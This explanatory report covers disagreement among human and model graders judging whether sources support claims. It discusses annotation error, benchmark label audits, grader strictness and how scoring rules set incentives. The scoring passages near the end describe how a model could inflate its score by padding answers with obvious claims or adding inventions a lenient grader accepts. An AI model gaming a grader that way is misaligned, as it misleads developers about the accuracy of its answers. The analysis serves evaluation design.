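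Some disagreements were only about the label. In one LiveNLI example, the source describes an author who began with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and the claim is that the hunches were unrealistic. Two annotators noted that nothing in the source shows this. One chose neutral and the other contradiction, but both would have rejected the claim as unsupported.

Annotators also differed in their individual habits. One LiveNLI annotator relied on inference from world knowledge in 54% of explanations, and another in only 16%. In VariErr, one annotator chose neutral for 44% of the items and another for nearly 60% of the same items. A small panel's result therefore depends partly on who is on it. Four annotators per dataset are too few to estimate how common each habit is. In addition, a single trained annotator sorted most of the explanations, although a second agreed well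 on a sample (a kappa of about 0.8).

Knowing why graders reject a claim helps a developer predict how new instructions will change their verdicts. Two graders could both reject claim D, that a clinic in England closed, one because she uses only the source and the other because he thinks the clinic could be in Leeds, Alabama. Telling them to allow common background knowledge would probably change her verdict but not his.

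### How much logical structure explains

If disagreement came mostly from words like "not", "every" and "most", a developer could find the difficult claims automatically. Such words affect whether another word in the sentence can be replaced with a more general or more specific one without making a true sentence false. "Some dogs bark" implies that some animals bark, because "dogs" can be replaced with a more general word. In "No dogs bark", it can only be replaced with a more specific word, so the sentence implies that no puppies bark but not that no animals do. Readers who lose track of which replacement is allowed could easily reach the wrong answer.

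Choi wrote a program that sorts claims by these properties and applied it to the 3,113 SNLI and MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. Claims with a word that blocks or reverses the usual direction had somewhat higher entropy. But the program's four groups explained only 3.3% to 3.6% of the variance in entropy, and a model with 20 features of this sort explained about 5%. Given one item with above-median entropy and one with below-median entropy, the features predicted which was more disputed about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reasons annotators gave also did not differ noticeably between the groups.

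Even the small effect is uncertain. When Choi checked a sample by hand, about one in nine of the claims the program flagged contained no logical word in the relevant sense. It had flagged "little children", for example, as if "little" meant "not much". Errors at that rate could account for most of the difference if they fell on the most disputed items. ChaosNLI also leaves out the pairs on which people readily agreed, so the percentages might differ in an ordinary dataset. The result fits Jiang and de Marneffe's categories, in which the common causes of disagreement are probable inferences and loose word meanings. Searching for logical words would miss most of the claims people disagree about.

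### From sentence pairs to graded answers

These findings do not transfer directly to grading. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes how SNLI's creators gave people a photo caption and asked for three sentences, one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. About a third of the pairs are therefore uncertain by design, and ChaosNLI draws on the most disputed pairs. Model answers are mostly easier to judge. In VeriGray, for example, the source supported about three quarters of the sentences. A typical graded answer should contain a much smaller share of disputed claims than ChaosNLI does.

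Many graders also need only two verdicts, supported or not supported, so they can ignore disagreements between neutral and contradiction. Jiang and de Marneffe counted 604 ChaosNLI items from MNLI on which no label got 60 votes. In 205 of them, about a third, neutral and contradiction were the only labels with at least 20 votes. Most graders would reject those claims whichever of the two labels they preferred. One such claim, that some men in a bar did not appreciate a woman's figure, got 56 votes for contradiction and 44 for neutral. The votes have an entropy of 0.99 bits, but nobody thought the source supported the claim.

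Coreference should also cause less trouble, because an answer about the Leeds item is clearly about the same clinic. It can still be a problem if the program that splits an answer into claims produces a claim without its context, such as "He declined to comment."

The other causes of disagreement remain, because answers contain probable inferences, loosely chosen words and small additions. A long source does not necessarily settle these cases, since Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people disagreed more when they had more context. A grader is also more likely to overlook the relevant sentence in a longer source. Annotators often disagreed about the Japanese summaries that Tanaka and colleagues studied, so disagreement is not limited to short pairs written for NLI.

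Even when three graders all accept a claim, a substantial minority of readers might still reject it. In a pilot study, Nie and colleagues collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy of the new labels was 0.31, well below the 0.80 for disputed SNLI pairs but above the zero that full agreement would give.

### Whether models can predict the disagreement

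A grading model could help by estimating how many people would accept a claim, but early models were poor at this. Nie and colleagues tested NLI models that gave each label a probability. On the MNLI items, those probabilities were about as far from the share of people who chose each label as a guess of one third would be. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3 to predict these shares in LiveNLI, and it did only slightly better than the same guess.

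Newer models reason at length before they answer, and developers often train them on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether this helps models predict how annotators disagree. They compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family with ordinary chat models built on the same base models, in five sizes. The models predicted what share of annotators would call a post hateful, see a given emotion in it, or prefer one chatbot reply to another.

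On items where people were closely divided, the reasoning models came closer to the human shares in only 18% of the comparisons. Longer reasoning rarely helped. But asking the chat models to write out their reasoning helped in 70% of the comparisons on those items, so reasoning itself does not seem to be the problem. Ni and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards finding a single correct answer. In the sample of outputs they read, those from the reasoning models were usually based on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while those from the chat models took account of differences in people's backgrounds.

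None of those tasks is NLI, and judging whether a post is hateful depends more on a person's values than judging whether a text supports a claim does. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) used ChaosNLI itself to measure the probabilities that seven open reasoning models gave each label before and after writing out their reasoning. On the MNLI items, the probabilities moved closer to the shares of people who chose each label for six of the seven models, although accuracy on the majority label fell for five. Across all three parts of ChaosNLI, the match with people improved in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and part.

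They then gave each model reasoning written by the others. On the MNLI items, the reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy but less than 9% of the variation in how well the probabilities matched people's. How well they matched depended mostly on which model was reading the text. The reasoning seems to determine which label gets the highest probability, while each model divides the remaining probability in its own way.

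The two studies do not contradict each other. Ni and colleagues compared models with different training, while Chen, Hull and colleagues compared the same models before and after reasoning. All seven models in the Chen and Hull study had already been trained to reason, so its results cannot show whether that training made them worse at predicting disagreement in NLI. Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026.

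Larger models may not solve the problem. Ni and colleagues found that model size improved predictions of the majority label more reliably than predictions of how annotators split. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) reports that larger models in content moderation were more confident than smaller ones and further from the human labels. Human labels help more. In some of Ni and colleagues' tests, small models trained on thousands of them beat the best large models. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a language model examples of one annotator's labels and had it predict that person's next ones. Adding up these individual predictions gave competitive estimates of the overall split. The team was taking part in a competition that included VariErr among its four datasets, which Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*.

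A developer who wants to try this needs to keep each grader's verdicts separately, because majority labels don't show how many graders disagreed. How the model is asked also matters. Ni and colleagues got better estimates by asking a model directly what percentage of annotators would choose a label than by asking for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers. On closely divided items, the direct question did better in 98% of the comparisons. A grading model may accept claim F ten times out of ten and still estimate, when asked, that a third of readers would reject it.

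## Annotation error, ambiguity and legitimate disagreement

Suppose ten graders check claim E, that staff at the Leeds clinic had not been told before 1 May. Six accept it and four reject it. One of the four misread "1 May" as "1 April" and would change her verdict if someone pointed this out. Another noticed that the item does not say what staff were told on 1 May. He thinks they were told the closing date, so they could already have known the clinic would close. The other two read the item as the majority did, but do not think a reporter's silence about an earlier warning shows there was none.

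The first grader made an annotation error. The second read the text differently, and the last two applied a stricter standard. The second, third and fourth rejections are human label variation, which is disagreement among competent annotators that does not come from mistakes. All four graders recorded the same verdict, "not supported", so a developer cannot distinguish the error from the legitimate disagreements using the verdicts alone.

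Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, try to separate error from variation by looking at what causes a disagreement. They start from the causes Jiang and de Marneffe listed for NLI. They consider a disagreement legitimate if the sentences are ambiguous. For example, "John likes Mary" seems to contradict "John doesn't know Mary", unless Mary is a celebrity whom John admires from a distance. If the disagreement comes from unclear guidelines, better instructions can usually fix it.

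Annotators' habits are harder to classify. Jayaweera and Dorr think that people who accept a claim because it shares many words with the source are probably making an error. In their example, sunlight turns a woman's auburn hair gold in the source, but in the claim her hair turns gold before the sunlight reaches it. However, they count accepting small additions as a real difference in interpretation, so by their rule the 97 people who accepted the invented words "said the report" made no error. They also acknowledge that there is no established method for telling the causes apart.

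### Variation as signal

The term "human label variation" comes from *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022). Plank prefers it to "disagreement", which implies that only one view can be right. Researchers usually reduce several labels to one "gold" label by majority vote, or delete items that annotators disagree on. Plank argues that this makes sense for questions like "Does this image contain a bird?" but often not for questions about language. If someone asks "Everything ok?" and the reply is "I'm just mad at my agent", annotators can reasonably differ on whether that means yes or no.

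Storing a single label for a disputed item causes problems at every later stage, because training pushes the model towards that label and testing marks every other answer wrong. Deleting disputed items wastes data, and Plank cites evidence that it can also produce worse models. She therefore asks researchers to publish each annotator's labels.

Plank accepts that some of the variation is just carelessness. Her definition excludes attention slips, and in slides for a keynote the same year she wrote that they "play a non-negligible role". Slips matter most when a minority is small. If each grader clicks the wrong button 5% of the time, a panel of 100 will produce about five wrong votes on a claim that everybody accepts, and those votes will look the same as votes from five people with a good objection. Plank lists separating errors from signal as an open problem that researchers have largely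 overlooked.

### Asking annotators to judge their own reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, addressed this problem with two rounds of annotation. In the first, four people gave each of 500 NLI items one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same people saw all the explanations for each item, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

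Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the annotators who chose it still endorses their own explanation. An answer of "I don't know" does not count as an endorsement. The researchers also tried a second test, which requires at least two of the other three annotators to accept an explanation.

| | Explanations | Labels, counted once per item | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
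|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1,933 | 878 | 0.35 |
| Endorsed by their own author | 1,712 | 749 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by at least two others | 1,601 | 642 | 0.69 |

Annotators no longer endorsed about 11% of their own explanations, and 129 of the 878 labels (15%) were errors. Of the 500 items, 188 (38%) had at least one of these unendorsed explanations. Much of the variation remained after the errors were removed, with an average of 1.5 labels per item. These rates should be lower on ordinary data, because all 500 items came from the disputed pairs in ChaosNLI.

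The two tests sometimes conflict. One source says that the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the claim is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction because the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. She later rejected her explanation, presumably because the source gives a low price but no maximum, while two of the other three annotators accepted it. Her label is therefore an error under the first test but valid under the second.

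Weber-Genzel and colleagues define an error by the first test, whether the annotator later withdraws the label. This test misses an error when the annotator misreads the source the same way twice, and it can count a defensible minority view as an error if the annotator drops it after reading three explanations on the other side. Withdrawal is close to the definition of annotation error, but it also depends on how easily annotators change their minds.

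An unpopular label is often not a mistake. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how few of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators had chosen them. Of the 100 least popular labels, 35 were errors. For each of the other 65, at least one person had chosen the label, explained it and still endorsed the explanation a month or more later. GPT-4, which was given the explanations, found more errors, with 46 among the 100 labels it ranked as most suspect. Ranking by the other annotators' judgments put 47 errors in the top 100, and a random ranking would put about 15 there.

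### An audit of 14 benchmarks

Errors and disputed labels also affect the tests that developers use to choose a grader. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks. Each item consisted of a document, a statement and a human label for whether the document supports the statement. The researchers had already removed statements that were copied from the document or too vague to check, such as "The band will be inducted anyway".

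Seo and colleagues used models to find suspicious labels because checking every item by hand would have taken too long. Four language models graded each item and explained their verdicts. On 40% of the items, at least one verdict differed from the human label. Another model then checked the explanations for completeness, logical coherence and sound reasoning. The researchers kept only the items where an explanation passed all three checks, which left 344 items, about a fifth of the total.

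Two of the paper's authors judged whether the model's reasoning on each of these items was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. When both found nothing debatable, they counted the item as mislabelled if both judged the reasoning correct, and as a model error if both judged it incorrect. They counted all other items as ambiguous. They initially agreed on only 52% of the items, so the team reviewed many of the disagreements to catch slips. The final count was 159 ambiguous items, 117 mislabelled items and 68 model errors.

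The ambiguous and mislabelled items make up about 16% of the 1,749. The true share in this sample could be higher, because Seo and colleagues inspected only items on which at least one of the four models disputed the label, so they would have missed any annotator's mistake that all four models shared. They also warn against applying the 16% to the full benchmarks, since they had filtered the items and balanced the labels.

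They sorted the ambiguous items into four kinds, with 2.5% left over:

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Document | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 38% | A profile of a fashion photographer called Richardson, with no first name | Terry Richardson is a famous photographer |
| Linguistic | 30% | A betting company's spokesperson says of a tweet, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant" | The company apologised for the tweet |
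| Knowledge | 20% | A table of sounds in the Araona language includes the phonetic symbol ɲ | Araona has the Spanish ñ |
| Numerical | 10% | The average American man weighs 197.9 pounds | The average is around 198 pounds |

Only the linguistic items clearly involve words with more than one reading. The others mostly depend on how much support a grader demands, for example whether a surname is enough to identify someone or whether a reader may add a fact about phonetics. The knowledge items resemble VeriGray's Out-Dependent sentences, and there seems to be little reason to reject "around 198". So perhaps two thirds of the items that Seo and colleagues call ambiguous reflect disagreements about standards, and better instructions could settle many of them.

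Cleaning the data changed the ranking of the nine graders that Seo and colleagues compared. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for grading, fell from second place to fifth, behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 and two other reasoning models. Its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts) rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but the three models that overtook it improved more. Before the cleaning, less than four points had separated second place from fifth.

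The cleaning may have favoured the larger models. Seo and colleagues could correct a label only if one of their four general-purpose models had disputed it, and every correction changed the label to match that model's judgment. They left those four out of the ranking to avoid bias, but models with similar training, such as o1 and o3-mini from OpenAI, may make similar judgments. The four models were also told to accept statements that the document "strongly implied". Some benchmarks may have used a stricter rule, so a label that correctly followed that rule could look wrong. The cleaning did move the data towards acceptance. Unsupported statements fell from 869 to 693, while supported ones rose from 872 to 897, even though the ambiguous items had been removed.

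When Seo and colleagues tested the nine graders on only the ambiguous items, using the original labels, all nine did worse than random guessing. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 13.5, and o1 scored 9.4. Seo and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks treat ambiguous cases differently. The way items were selected probably also explains much of the low scores, because an item could enter this set only if a model had disagreed with its label. The scores are therefore poor evidence that Llama handles ambiguity better than o1. More usefully, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on 85% of the clean items but only 69% of the ambiguous ones.

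### FaithBench: "benign" and "questionable"

Seo and colleagues removed ambiguous items from their main test. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, kept such cases and gave them labels of their own. They collected 750 summaries by ten models, mostly ones on which automatic graders disagreed. Eleven annotators, most of them experts on hallucination, marked every suspicious passage with one of three labels:

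- *Unwanted*: a clear hallucination that contradicts the source, or that is neither supported by it nor true.
- *Benign*: a clear hallucination that a reader would accept or welcome, because world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports it.
- *Questionable*: not clearly a hallucination, so that the answer may depend on whom you ask.

A summary with no marked passages is "consistent", and any other summary takes the worst label any annotator gave to any part of it. Developers can use the labels to see how a model's error rate depends on what counts as an error. The table gives the rates for three of the ten models, with their ranks in brackets.

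| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% (1st) | 53% (joint 1st) | 67% (2nd) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% (2nd) | 53% (joint 1st) | 61% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% (joint 3rd) | 61% (4th) | 83% (7th) |

These models are old, and the rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose difficult cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks lower when benign hallucinations count because in 21% of its summaries the worst hallucination was benign.

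The labels are useful only if annotators apply them consistently, and they had trouble doing so. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.749 for consistent against unwanted summaries. It fell to 0.679 when Bao and colleagues added benign as a third category, and to 0.582 when they instead added questionable and merged benign with consistent. Even these figures come from after a second round, in which annotators discussed their differences. In the first round, alpha could be as low as zero. (In their 2024 preprint, Bao and colleagues gave the 0.679 for a different grouping, with benign merged into consistent, so the effect of the benign label is uncertain.)

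Part of the problem lies in how the labels are defined. To call a passage questionable, an annotator has to predict whether other people would disagree about it, rather than judge the passage itself. To call it benign, the annotator has to guess whether readers would welcome it. The benign label also covers claims supported by logical reasoning, which many graders would not call hallucinations. Two annotators could agree that the Leeds closure probably surprised staff and still label claim F differently, one as benign because common sense supports it and the other as questionable because some people would object. Bao and colleagues admit that agreement on the two labels is low and that the field needs a better taxonomy.

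### Missed errors in medical answers

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) tested whether asking an expert settles disagreements about chatbot answers to questions on cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. The study is about factuality, so the annotators had no single source to check against, but the problems it describes also arise in grading faithfulness.

The first annotators were AI researchers, medical professionals and students training for medical jobs. They judged each answer in sections, each roughly a paragraph or list item. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 85% of the time, but alpha was only 0.15, because nearly all of that agreement was on sections without errors. Of the 1,741 sections that contained claims, the annotators disagreed about 402 and unanimously found an error in only six.

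Cecil and Freedman then had GPT-5 look for errors, and it flagged another 389 sections that no annotator had marked. With a few more doubtful cases, this brought the total to 834 sections for *adjudication*, a review of disputed verdicts by another person. Medical experts reviewed them all, and professional fact-checkers separately reviewed them against published evidence. Both groups found errors in most of the sections. Measured against either group's verdicts, a single first annotator had caught only about a fifth of the errors.

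GPT-5 looked like a much better grader after the adjudication. Among the sections on which the first annotators were unanimous, it caught five of the six errors but flagged so many other sections that its precision (the share of flagged sections that contain an error) was 2%. Against the adjudicated labels, the same verdicts had a precision of 90%. A developer with only the first set of labels would have rejected GPT-5 because nearly all its flags looked like false alarms.

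The 90% figure is probably too high, though. The adjudicators read GPT-5's comments before deciding, and Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a convincing but wrong comment could have influenced them. GPT-5 also helped choose which sections they saw. New runs of GPT-5, whose findings nobody had adjudicated, had lower precision and caught fewer errors, although they still caught far more than a single annotator.

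Some of the "missed" errors also came from differences in standards. The first annotators had instructions not to check references, and their verdicts on a section did not cover missing information, but the adjudicators sometimes counted problems of both kinds as errors. In a second test, on the existing MedExpert dataset, medical experts confirmed 78% of the errors that GPT-5 found in sections the dataset's annotators had left unmarked. Some of those errors, such as one about how to classify a cheese, may also have been outside what the annotators were looking for.

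The adjudicators did not always agree with one another either. Two medical experts judging the same section agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Medical experts and fact-checkers agreed with each other on 73% of the sections. In 12% of their judgments, the experts said they would need to do more research. Unlike Weber-Genzel and colleagues, Cecil and Freedman did not ask adjudicators to revisit their verdicts later, so they could not separate slips from real disagreement.

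### What a grading standard can do with disagreement

The ten graders of claim E show what the main options lose:

| Method | Result for claim E | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Supported | The three reasoned rejections |
| A third label | Disputed | The size of the majority and the reasons for the split |
| A distribution of labels | 60% supported | The difference between the misreading and the reasoned rejections |
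| Expert adjudication | Whatever the expert decides | Every standard except the expert's |
| A narrower instruction | Depends on the instruction | The graders' own sense of what the item suggests |

Majority vote is simple and works well against random slips, because several graders rarely make the same one. It does not help when most graders overlook the same thing, as the medical annotators did. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) also lists Dawid-Skene and MACE, which estimate how reliable each annotator is. MACE also estimates who is answering without reading. Such methods infer reliability largely from agreement with other people, so a careful grader with an unusually strict standard can look careless.

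A third label keeps disputed claims out of both the supported and the unsupported categories. FaithBench shows how hard such a label is to apply when its definition refers to what other people might think. A label that asks graders only about their own view is easier to apply. For example, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding a "maybe" option to yes-or-no questions and telling graders to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable.

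Guerdan and colleagues would let each grader select every verdict that seems reasonable, which they call a *response set*, because a forced choice hides what graders think. Suppose 100 people grade claim F. Thirty think that only "supported" is reasonable, 30 think that only "not supported" is, and 40 think that either would do. If those 40 all choose "supported" when forced to pick one, the vote is 70 to 30. If they all choose "not supported", it is 30 to 70, although nobody's opinion of the claim has changed. With response sets, 70 people would select each verdict in both cases.

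Their model of the process separates error from real variation. Let θ be the shares of graders who hold each response set after careful thought. A matrix **E** describes how slips change those sets, and a matrix **F** describes how people pick one answer from a set. The shares that the developer observes are then

O = **F**(**E**θ).

Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if annotators make no mistakes, a developer cannot recover θ from O when the form offers fewer options than there are possible response sets. Adding a "maybe" option to the form makes it possible to recover θ.

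This matters when a developer chooses a model to replace human graders. If people tend to reject claims that could be rated either way and a model tends to accept them, the two will seem to disagree even when their underlying judgments are the same. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tests nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Choosing a model by its agreement with forced choices sometimes led to one that performed 31% worse than the model chosen with response sets.

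**A distribution of labels** preserves the size of each minority, as Plank wants, but it needs many graders per claim and counts misreadings as opinions. In simulations for the first version of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of model more than any other change they tried. With a "maybe" option, one rating worked about as well as three without it. Raters' slips affected the choice of model less than forced choices did, but they greatly affected estimates of how common a property was. A developer who wants to know what share of a model's claims is unsupported should therefore worry about slips more than one who only wants to pick the best grader.

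Expert adjudication can catch errors that a whole panel misses, especially when the expert also sees a model's objections. But a second expert might decide differently, and storing only the final verdict hides this. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of questions about cancer patients' records, the adjudicator also recorded whether two conflicting answers meant the same thing, differed in a way that would not change a clinical decision, or would lead to different treatment. The adjudicator could also decline to answer, and those questions were dropped.

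A narrower instruction works best when graders disagree because they apply different standards. "Do not conclude anything from what the source leaves out" would lead most graders to reject claim E, and "assume that the source mentions every earlier announcement" would lead most to accept it. Neither would help the grader who misread the date. Instructions also change how models grade. Seo and colleagues first told o1 to accept whatever the document strongly implied, and it accepted 87% of the contextually ambiguous statements. It accepted 60% after they told it to reject any statement containing information missing from the document and gave it nine worked examples.

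Cecil and Freedman warn, however, that tighter guidelines could define accuracy too narrowly to match what people ordinarily mean by "correct". For instance, a ban on drawing conclusions from a source's silence would also exclude the two days' notice in claim C.

A developer can combine these methods, starting by asking graders to explain each verdict. Graders who reread their explanations can withdraw verdicts they gave by mistake, and the remaining explanations show whether a disagreement comes from the wording or from the grading standard. An instruction can settle many disagreements about the standard, and the developer can record the distribution of verdicts for the rest. The four VariErr annotators each spent about 41 hours on 500 short items, so for long documents this process is probably practical only on a sample of disputed claims.

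## Strictness as a threshold, and how claims add up to a score

*Strictness* is how much support a grader demands before accepting a claim. Two graders can agree that the closure in the Leeds item probably surprised staff and still give different verdicts on claim F, because one is stricter. Suppose a grader rates the support for claims C, F and G at 90, 60 and 5 out of 100. C and F pass with a cut-off of 50, but only C passes with a cut-off of 80, even though the ratings haven't changed.

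A strict grader is not necessarily an accurate one. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), a study of grading models that can process images, separates the two qualities with a method from signal detection theory. Let *h* be the share of supported claims that a grader accepts and *f* the share of unsupported claims that it accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

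d′ = z(*h*) − z(*f*) and c = −½ [z(*h*) + z(*f*)],

where d′ measures how well the grader tells supported claims from unsupported ones, and c measures how reluctant it is to accept anything.

A hypothetical strict grader accepts 20% of sound inferences and 5% of inventions, while a lenient one accepts 95% and 60%. Their values of c are 1.24 and −0.95, respectively. The strict grader is worse at telling inferences from inventions, with a d′ of 0.80 compared with 1.39. If the lenient grader raised its cut-off until it accepted only 5% of inventions, it would still accept about 40% of sound inferences, assuming its ratings follow normal curves.

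For this reason, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, ask each grading model for a rating and apply the cut-off themselves. They prove that a worse grader can appear more sensitive than a better one if each uses its own cut-off. They tested seven models on small edits to scientific claims. At cut-offs where the models kept the same verdict after about 95% of harmless edits, the models changed it after only 32% of edits that affected whether a claim went beyond its evidence. A different cut-off could catch more of those edits, but it would also change the verdict after more of the harmless ones.

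Overall accuracy can hide differences in strictness. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models grade 600 answers to difficult exam questions against the correct answers. Average accuracy was 96.5% across 60 combinations of model, instructions and reasoning effort. Leniency, which they define as the share of a grader's mistakes that are wrong acceptances, fell from 81% with minimal instructions to 52% with long ones. At the average error rate, a grader makes about 21 mistakes in 600, so wrong acceptances fell from roughly 17 to 11. The choice of model mattered more. On 124 answers where the combinations nearly all agreed, one model erred only by accepting wrong answers, while three others erred only by rejecting correct ones. Strictness probably varies more when graders check an answer against a source, because that leaves more room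 for interpretation than comparing it with a known correct answer.

### When a claim is worth making

A grader's strictness is separate from the size of the penalty for rejected claims, though people sometimes call a scoring system strict because the penalty is large. A lenient grader can apply a heavy penalty to the few claims it rejects. A developer also has to decide whether additional claims can raise an answer's score.

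Suppose that an accepted claim earns 1 point, a rejected claim costs *L* points, and a claim that the model leaves out earns nothing. If *p* is the chance that the grader accepts a claim, making the claim earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. By the same reasoning as in the earlier calculation of harm, this is more than zero when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the same threshold for a model that can answer a question or decline. A penalty of 3, for example, makes answering worthwhile above 75%, and with no penalty any guess is worth making. The idea is familiar from exams. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), mentions India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT, which took points off for wrong answers. (That version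 gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues use *p* for the chance that the answer is correct. When a fallible grader checks claims against a source, *p* is the chance that the grader *accepts* the claim. That chance also depends on how strict the grader is. The table shows the average payoff for the two invented graders when *L* is 1.

| Claim | Strict grader accepts | Payoff | Lenient grader accepts | Payoff |
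|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound inference | 20% | −0.6 | 95% | +0.9 |
| Invention | 5% | −0.9 | 60% | +0.2 |

The strict grader lowers a model's score for making a sound inference, even if the model is certain of it, and the lenient grader raises its score for inventing things.

The developer could correct both problems by changing the penalty, *L*. With the strict grader, sound inferences raise the score on average if *L* is below 0.25, while inventions do so only if it is below about 0.05. A penalty of 0.1 would encourage inferences and discourage inventions. With the lenient grader, the penalty has to be much higher, between 1.5 and 19, to do the same. At 4, a sound inference adds 0.75 to the score on average and an invention subtracts 1. To choose a penalty, the developer would first have to estimate the acceptance rates, which vary from one kind of claim to another.

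Some benchmarks already use penalties. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, subtracts a point for each wrong answer. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) used a penalty of 4 to compare three commercial systems that answer questions from documents. The penalty applied even to true answers if the documents did not contain them. Google's system had the highest accuracy before penalties, but OpenAI's came first at every penalty from 1 to 9. At a penalty of 4, the system from CustomGPT.ai, where all three researchers work, came last. Their figures imply that CustomGPT.ai's system would overtake Google's at a penalty of about 6.

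The break-even rule may not carry over to training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose one of four answers earns 1 and the other three earn −*L*. The advantages are 1.73 and −0.58 whether *L* is 1 or 9. The size matters only in groups with at least three different rewards, for example when one answer makes an accepted claim, another makes a rejected claim and a third leaves the claim out.

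### The share of supported claims

Many scores, including *FActScore*, are just the share of claims that the grader accepts, with no explicit penalty. Suppose a model could make five claims, with acceptance chances of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50. If it makes all five, the expected share is their average, 0.81. If it makes only the three most likely to be accepted, the expected share rises to 0.95, and if it makes only the first, the expected share is 0.99.

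Under this rule, a claim raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be accepted than the average claim already in the answer, so the better the answer, the harder it is for another claim to help. For example, a claim with a 90% chance of acceptance lowers the expected score of an answer whose other claims average 97%, though the same claim would be well worth making with a penalty of 1.

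A model can also raise its share of accepted claims by padding the answer. *Core* (2024) raises the possibility that a model could state obvious facts or repeat the claims most likely to be true. An answer consisting of one claim with a 50% chance of acceptance has an expected score of 0.50. Adding nine claims with a 99% chance each raises the expected score to 0.94, although the first claim is no better supported.

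One remedy is to give credit for length. *VERISCORE* (2024) uses a measure called F1@K, which combines the share of claims accepted with the number accepted, up to a target *K*. In *VERISCORE*, the target is the median number of claims that models make in a given subject area. If an answer has *C* claims and the grader accepts *S* of them, then as long as *S* does not exceed *K*,

F1@K = 2*S* / (*C* + *K*).

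The next table shows how four scores change as the model adds the five claims, starting with the best. The last column assumes the grader judges each claim independently.

| Claims made | Expected share accepted | Expected F1@K, with *K* = 5 | Expected points, with *L* = 1 | Chance that all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 1.88 | 94% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 2.68 | 85% |
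| 4 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 3.08 | 59% |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 3.08 | 30% |

The grader is equally strict in every column, but a model would score highest by making one claim under the first and last rules, five under F1@K, and four or five under the points rule.

Giving credit for length can also reward invention. Until the answer reaches the target, adding a claim raises the expected F1@K if the claim's chance of acceptance is more than half the current score. That threshold is never above 50%, so until then, adding an invention that the lenient grader accepts 60% of the time always raises the expected score. The strict grader accepts a sound inference only 20% of the time, so adding one helps only while the score is below 0.40.

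The all-or-nothing rule, which the FACTS benchmark uses, is much harder on long answers. If an answer has 20 claims and each independently has a 95% chance of being accepted, the expected share of accepted claims is 95%, but the chance that all 20 pass is only 36%. For the whole answer to have a 90% chance of passing, each claim would need a chance of about 99.5%. Real verdicts are not fully independent, because a grader who misreads one passage may reject every claim based on it. The true chance that all 20 pass is therefore probably somewhat higher than 36%.

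The all-or-nothing rule also increases the effect of strictness. An answer might contain 19 copied claims, each with a 99% chance of acceptance, and one sound inference that a strict grader accepts 20% of the time. The inference lowers the expected share of accepted claims from 99% to 95%, but under the all-or-nothing rule it lowers the chance of passing from 83% to 17%.

### Averaging bias

Most benchmarks for testing graders treat a summary as faithful only if the source supports all of it. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people who give one verdict on a whole summary accept it when most of it is right, a tendency they call *averaging bias*. They had five open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, judge the summaries in four benchmarks sentence by sentence. For each summary, they took both the minimum of the verdicts (0 if any sentence fails) and the average, and measured how closely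 each correlated with the benchmark's label for the whole summary. The table gives the correlations for the largest model, Qwen3-32B.

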